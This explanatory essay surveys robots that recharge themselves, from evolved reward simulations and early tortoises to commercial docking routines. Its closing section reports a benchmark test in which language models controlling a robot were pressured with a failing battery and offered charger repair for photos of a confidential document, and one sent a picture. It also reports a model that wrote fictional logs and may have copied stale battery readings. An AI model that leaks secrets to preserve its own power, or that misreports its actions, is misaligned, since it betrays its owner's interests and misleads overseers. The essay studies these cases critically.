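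This weakens the claim that an inherited reward reflects what an agent needs. Selection removes a bad reward only if it reduces the number of offspring enough. A robot that evolved in a place with plenty of chargers might similarly inherit a liking for a faulty charger that drains its battery, and this liking would become a serious problem only when working chargers became scarce.

### Predators, pitfalls and restraint

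An agent can learn from hunger because it usually survives it, but it cannot learn from its own death. Kanagawa and Doya (2025) therefore argue in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* that an animal needs an innate fear of predators. Similarly, a robot that nobody will rescue cannot learn from a flat battery.

They added predators that eat the other agents and gain 60 percent of their prey's energy. Both species inherited rewards for eating, for moving, and for seeing prey or a predator nearby. All agents again learned their movements from scratch. Each of the five runs lasted 10.24 million steps, and the prey went through almost 500 generations.

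Most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. This negative reward was stronger when predators had a wider reach. But in two of the five runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong reward for seeing other prey. These prey gathered in groups, which may have protected them well enough to make fear unnecessary. In one run, a line of prey that grouped together and a line that fled coexisted for millions of steps, somewhat like Elfwing's foragers and trackers.

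More surprisingly, the predators' own reward for food became negative on average when they had the widest reach. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept these predators from wiping out their prey. In one run that the researchers excluded from the averages, the predators had high rewards for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population collapsed, and the predators starved. The explanation is plausible but rests on few runs, and the researchers did not test it by putting greedy predators into a restrained population.

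A larger reward for energy may not always improve survival. When taking energy reduces the future supply, as with battery packs that refill slowly, a colony of robots eager to recharge could use up the energy it depends on. This could not happen in the Cyber Rodent simulations because captured packs reappeared immediately.

In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent per collision. Prey in the main experiment typically needed to keep between 10 and 20 units to survive, so a single collision could be critical. In all five runs that did not end in extinction, the reward for seeing a pitfall became positive, so fear of pitfalls did not evolve, and many agents died beside one.

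The apparent reason is that food piled up around the pitfalls, where fewer agents went to eat it. Agents that approached the pitfalls found more food and had more children, even though some died. This would be poor self-maintenance for an individual robot, but it worked for the population because the survivors' offspring outnumbered the losses. Such losses would matter more to an owner with five expensive robots.

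### The case for survival first

In 2019, Doya and Taniguchi drew on the Cyber Rodents to propose that designers should let an artificial agent acquire the ability to survive and reproduce before giving it a specific task. A physical robot would first learn to capture energy, avoid danger and reproduce, guided by innate behaviors and basic rewards. It would then explore and build models of its surroundings, guided by rewards for exploring. Finally, people would teach it a task by adding social rewards, much as they train animals or educate children.

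Doya and Taniguchi object that in ordinary AI, a person defines the problem, collects the data and designs the network. A system that does well on many such problems may be only a collection of specialized systems with a switch between them. An agent that has to live in an environment must find its own goals, which they consider the surest way to human-level flexibility. They add that basing an agent's goals on survival and reproduction might spare designers from programming common sense, such as not destroying oneself or not doing things that others hate.

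They acknowledge that this route is long for anyone with a well-defined task, and that copying human evolution step by step could take millions or billions of years. They answer that engineers can start from components that already work, and that robots, unlike animals, can share what they learn over a network. The colonies described here made little use of such sharing. Each of Elfwing's individuals, and each of Kanagawa and Doya's agents, learned everything from the beginning.

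They also expect many abnormal or poorly performing agents, which they think could serve as models of cognitive disorders, as well as forms of intelligence that may be "nothing like those on earth". They treat this mostly as a scientific opportunity. It is also a reason for caution for anyone who has to live or work with the agents, since the ones that liked poison or pitfalls were successful by the only standard the simulation had.

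The simulations only partly support the common-sense argument. Selection for survival produced agents that look for energy, but it did not reliably produce consideration for others. Elfwing's foragers benefited from individuals that waited for them, and a colony of only foragers left about a fifth fewer offspring than a colony of trackers. Doya and Taniguchi would presumably reply that the social rewards are meant to address this.

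But a trainer has to decide how large those rewards should be. In Kanagawa and Doya's 2024 runs, most food rewards ended above 4, and the limit was 10. If a trainer offered 5 points for help with a job, a hungry agent with an inherited food reward of 4 would help, but one with a food reward of 8 would eat first. The trainer would need to measure each agent's inherited rewards before deciding how much to offer, and do it again for its descendants.

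## Hand-designed and commercial robots that recharge themselves

An inventor in Bristol wired a robot to recharge itself more than forty years before the behavior evolved in robots in Lausanne. Evolving or learning a recharging routine takes thousands of trials, while designing one takes only an engineer's time, so it matters how well the designed routines worked.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist, had built two "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, by the end of 1949. He wanted to test whether a few richly connected parts could produce lifelike behavior. Each tortoise had a light-sensitive cell, a touch contact, two vacuum tubes and two motors, one to drive the front wheel and one to steer it. In the dark the steering motor ran constantly and the tortoise wandered in loops. A moderate light stopped the steering motor, so the tortoise drove towards it. A bright light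 started the steering again at half speed, and the tortoise veered off.

Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, explains how recharging was supposed to follow from these reactions. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. The lamp would repel a freshly charged tortoise, but as the battery ran down, the tortoise's tubes amplified less, so the lamp would stop repelling it and it would drive in. The charger would then hold it still until the battery was full, when the lamp would repel it again and it would leave.

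The design contained no battery sensor and no threshold. Low charge changed the tortoise's course only by weakening its circuit. This was elegant but hard to tune. Walter pointed out in his notes that a light looks four times as bright from half the distance. If a fresh tortoise turned away 60 cm from the lamp, its circuit would have to become 36 times less sensitive before it could get within 10 cm, and the same failing battery also had to drive the motors.

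Holland found no record that the whole recharging cycle ever worked. Walter admitted that most tortoises, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp set the first hutch on fire, and the replacement had a lamp but no charger. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a technical history, reports that nobody has seen the low-battery effect in the restored tortoise or produced it in the modern replicas, though the relays may only need fine adjustment.

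There is better evidence that the tortoises could reach the hutch. Walter took long-exposure photographs of Elsie with a candle on her back, and the trails of light lead into the hutch from two different starting points. A BBC newsreel from about 1950 also shows her going straight to the hutch, but Holland concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* gives the popular account, in which the tortoises danced near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in. The photographs show only that Elsie went in, not how much charge it had. The Lausanne test, in which the experimenters set the battery level by hand, is much stronger evidence that a robot's return depended on its battery level than anything that survives from Bristol.

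### The Hopkins Beast

In the early 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland built Mod II, or the Beast, a robot whose only job was to keep going in the laboratory's corridors. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Beast*, it had transistor circuits but no computer.

The Beast looked for ordinary wall outlets. Its head rolled along the wall. When the head touched a rectangle the size of an outlet's cover plate while the battery was low, the robot felt around, adjusted the height of its prongs and plugged itself in. Moravec (1998) notes in *Hopkins Beast* that a later version could spot outlets from a distance with a photocell.

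In the touch-only version, the robot apparently followed the walls at any charge, and low charge changed only what it did when it came to an outlet. This simple state-dependence made no allowance for distance, because the robot had no information about where the next outlet was. This behavior was good enough in a building with outlets along its corridors.

Elizabeth Hall (1964), in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself*, reported that the Beast had run for over 400 hours in almost a year and had spent more than three-fourths of that time at the outlets, leaving less than a quarter for roaming. By comparison, the energy budget of the real Khepera battery would let the robot work 57 percent of the time. The Beast's engineers gave a visiting reporter a charging time of about 40 minutes. If that was typical, each charge powered at most 13 minutes of travel, or about 240 m at the Beast's top speed of a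 foot per second.

Hall also wrote that the Beast survived without any human help, but engineers helped it during at least one survival test. *A Visit With Mod II* (1964) describes a test that was under way when the reporter arrived on a Monday. The previous Friday, the engineers had taken the robot on a cart to their workshop, where it finished charging and spent the weekend switched off. They then returned it to the same outlet and resumed the test.

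During the visit, the Beast went down the corridor and back along the other side, got its head stuck in a stair railing, freed itself, returned to the outlet where it had started and plugged in. It left before it was fully charged and moved in fits and starts. Its circuits heated up during charging and behaved abnormally until they cooled. In other tests, a sonar system had lost control of the robot in a part of the hall too far from either wall. The Beast sometimes wandered into an elevator, and the engineers accepted that this could end a test.

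A simulated battery that refills instantly leaves out effects such as this overheating, so a controller evolved with one has never had to deal with the minutes after a real charge.

### Working for the charger in Brussels

The chargers in Bristol, Maryland and Lausanne gave energy to any robot that reached them. Luc Steels and David McFarland wanted a robot that had to earn its supply, and at the Free University of Brussels in the 1990s they designed an arena in which it did. Constructor University's *Robot Ecosystem* describes three components:

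- A charging station with a bright white light on top, where robots refilled their batteries.
- Small mobile robots, built from construction kits such as LEGO.
- "Competitors", which were boxes containing lamps that drew on the same energy supply as the charging station. A robot could dim a box's lamp by knocking against it.

Every lit competitor therefore left less for the charger. Dimming the lamps was the robots' job, and the pay was energy.

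The fighting arose from two behaviors without being programmed explicitly. One steered the robot towards the lamps, and the other made it back off after a collision. All behaviors ran at once, and their effects on the motors added up. The robot drove at a box, hit it, retreated and was drawn back by the light, repeating this until the lamp dimmed and no longer attracted it. The program did not set the number of hits, so a tougher box automatically received more of them.

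When a robot adds up the steering signals from its behaviors, the signals can cancel. With the charger on the left and an equally bright box on the right, for example, the robot could head for the gap between them. Walter's tortoise avoided this problem because its rotating eye always detected one light before the other.

Several robots sharing the arena face a dilemma, because a robot that dims a lamp leaves more energy for all of them but uses its own energy to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dimming one box frees 6 units of energy for two robots to share equally, and that the robot that dims it uses 4 units.

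| | The other robot works | The other robot doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This robot works | Gains 2 | Loses 1 |
| This robot doesn't | Gains 3 | Gains 0 |

In a prisoners' dilemma between two robots, each does better by leaving the work to the other, whatever the other does, but if neither works, both gain nothing. Constructor University describes the ecosystem as a prisoners' dilemma with many players. An extended version of the ecosystem included the "head", a camera that could turn and tilt but couldn't drive to the charger, so it depended on cooperation.

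The Brussels arena comes closer to McFarland's idea of self-sufficiency than the Khepera arena does, since its robots had real batteries and a task that kept them supplied with energy. But the designers chose the attraction to the light, the retreat after a bump and the connection between lamps and charger, so only the details of the fighting were surprising. Learning came later, in *Robot Learning and Self-Sufficiency* (Birk, 1998), where a robot learned obstacle avoidance and light-guided recharging with its own energy use as feedback.

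### A docking routine, step by step

For a long time, people normally recharged research robots by hand. *Staying Alive*, a conference paper by Silverman, Nies and colleagues (2002), describes a system designed to automate recharging for the Pioneer 2DX, a wheeled research robot. The system consists of a stationary docking station, a matching mechanism on the robot, and software that monitors the battery voltage, controls docking and handles errors.

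1. **Decide to go.** The robot compares its battery reading with a threshold. In a patent application from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Cohen, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, likewise have the robot determine how much energy it has stored.
2. **Get near the dock.** The robot drives to a stored position on its map, or searches until it picks up a signal. *Recharge docking system for mobile robot*, a patent for a patrol robot, promises a way back from anywhere on the patrol path.
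3. **Line up.** Maps are rarely accurate to the last few centimeters, so the robot switches to a beacon or a printed marker. Many robot vacuums follow infrared beams from the dock.
4. **Make contact and check it.** The robot drives on until the contacts touch, then checks that current is flowing into the battery.
5. **Retry.** If no current flows within a set time, the robot backs off, lines up again and repeats the approach.

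The first step, detecting a low battery, is difficult because voltage is an indirect measure of charge. A 12-volt lead-acid battery at rest reads about 12.7 volts when full and about 12 volts when nearly empty. If it has an internal resistance of 0.05 ohms and the motors draw 5 amps, the reading drops by 0.25 volts, more than a third of that range, as soon as the robot accelerates. A program that acted on a single reading would send the robot home far too early, so it needs to average readings over time or measure while the robot stands still. Khepera's controller did not have this problem because its input was the exact charge value stored in software.

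For the fourth step, the later Pioneer 3 could use a docking accessory in which the robot lowers contacts from its underside onto a platform. According to ActivMedia Robotics' *Docking/Charging System*, the platform supplies power only after receiving a coded infrared signal from the robot. This presumably keeps the bare plates unpowered when no robot is on them.

The platform delivers up to 11.5 amps, of which at most 6 charge the batteries and the rest can run the robot's electronics. Charging three empty 21 amp-hour batteries would therefore take at least 10.5 hours. A robot with that charger could patrol by day and charge by night, but it would be poorly suited to working around the clock.

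Retrying makes docking much more reliable. If each attempt independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, a robot that tries once fails in one docking out of 20, while a robot that tries up to three times fails in one out of 8,000. At eight dockings a day, the first robot fails every two or three days on average, and the second fails once in nearly three years. The extra attempts use charge, so the threshold in the first step has to be a little higher.

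However, attempts are often not independent. If somebody has unplugged the dock or parked a chair in front of it, the third attempt will fail like the first. Suppose one docking in 1,000 has such a problem. The overall failure rate rises from one in 8,000 to about one in 900, and further retries make almost no difference. Once a routine has good retries, most of its remaining failures are ones the robot can't fix, so it next needs a way to call for help.

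### What months of operation can show

Because rare causes account for most failures, a recharging robot's reliability can only be measured over many dockings. If a robot docks 300 times in a row without failing, its failure rate under those conditions is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This takes over five weeks at eight dockings a day. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dockings without a failure, or about a year.

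Over months of use, people also move furniture, sunlight hits the sensors, contacts get dirty and batteries age, without any effort by an experimenter. A report of such a run should include how often and why people intervened, because a figure like the Beast's 400 hours covers both unaided operation and rides on a cart.

The evolved controllers have barely been tested by this standard. The best Khepera's long run used a simulated battery, so it did not test whether real contacts would corrode.

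However, an engineer decided that the vacuum cleaner should return at a certain charge, so even thousands of dockings cannot show how a robot would come to recharge if nobody had programmed it to. In the Lausanne and Okinawa experiments, researchers gave up reliability to study how recharging behavior originates.

### Changing the battery instead of charging it

Charging usually takes up more of a robot's energy budget than driving to the charger does. A robot can avoid most of this by swapping its empty battery for a full one. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech released a video in which its humanoid robot Walker S2 removes a spent battery from its own back, puts it in a charging rack and fits a fresh one. UBTech said the swap takes about three minutes.

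In the earlier example of a robot with a 40-minute battery and a four-minute round trip, replacing the 30-minute charge with a three-minute battery exchange would raise the share of time spent working from 51 to 84 percent. Exchanging batteries requires spare packs and a more delicate final step. A vacuum cleaner only has to bump into two contacts, whereas a humanoid has to grip a heavy pack behind its back and seat it properly, and dropping the pack could leave it with little power to try again.

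A promotional video shows that the exchange is possible, but not how often it fails or whether engineers scripted or trained the arm movements. Even if they trained the movements, the robot would have learned only how to change a battery. Its decision to do so could still depend on a threshold that an engineer set.

### A language model at a broken dock

In *Butter-Bench*, Andon Labs used a language model in place of the part of the program that decides what to do. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a research machine built on a wheeled iRobot base. The model chose among ready-made commands such as driving a distance, turning, taking a photo, checking the battery and docking, so it had to decide when to dock but not how.

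The failed docking described earlier happened during early development, when the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running out. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.5. Nothing happened to the robot beyond the failure to dock.

The model's text was far more dramatic. Its first replies made sensible suggestions, but it then wrote pages of mock error reports, a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety", and a musical about being unable to find the dock. In one entry, it wrote that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". None of this describes anything that happened to the robot. A language model trained on a lot of fiction about malfunctioning computers can continue a log of repeated failures in that style.

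Two details of the log suggest how this happened. Each new round began with the same instruction to redock, so the repetition came at least as much from the program around the model as from the model itself. The battery readings also never changed. The second reply and the musical, labelled as round 25, both give 19 percent, 14.11 volts and a current of −0.91 amps. The negative current means that the battery was draining, so the voltage should have changed over that many attempts. Either the robot returned an old measurement, or the model had stopped checking and was copying the numbers from its earlier replies. If the model was copying, it may have written about the later attempts without making them.

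Andon Labs could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but it produced nothing like the monologue. A simple docking program would have handled the situation better than any of them, by stopping after a few attempts, sending one message and switching off everything it didn't need.

The benchmark's regular trials also show why a trip to the charger is not evidence of concern for the battery. In one task, the user asked the robot to deliver butter and then return to its charger. Grok 4 announced its arrival and issued the docking command six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter. The robot had started with enough charge and docked because the user had told it to.

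The team then deliberately put the models under pressure by making them believe that the battery was nearly empty and the charger broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for pictures of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though Andon Labs suspects it may not have recognized the content as confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the text on the screen but gave the laptop's location.

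These exchanges can't establish that a model gave up a secret to get its charger repaired. The requests came from a person the robot was supposed to assist, so the model might have complied at any charge level. Testing this would require repeating the same requests with a full battery and a working dock, often enough to compare how often the model complied in each condition. A model that did give up a secret to get its charger repaired would pass the last of the five tests in an unwelcome way, by seeking charge against its owner's interests.
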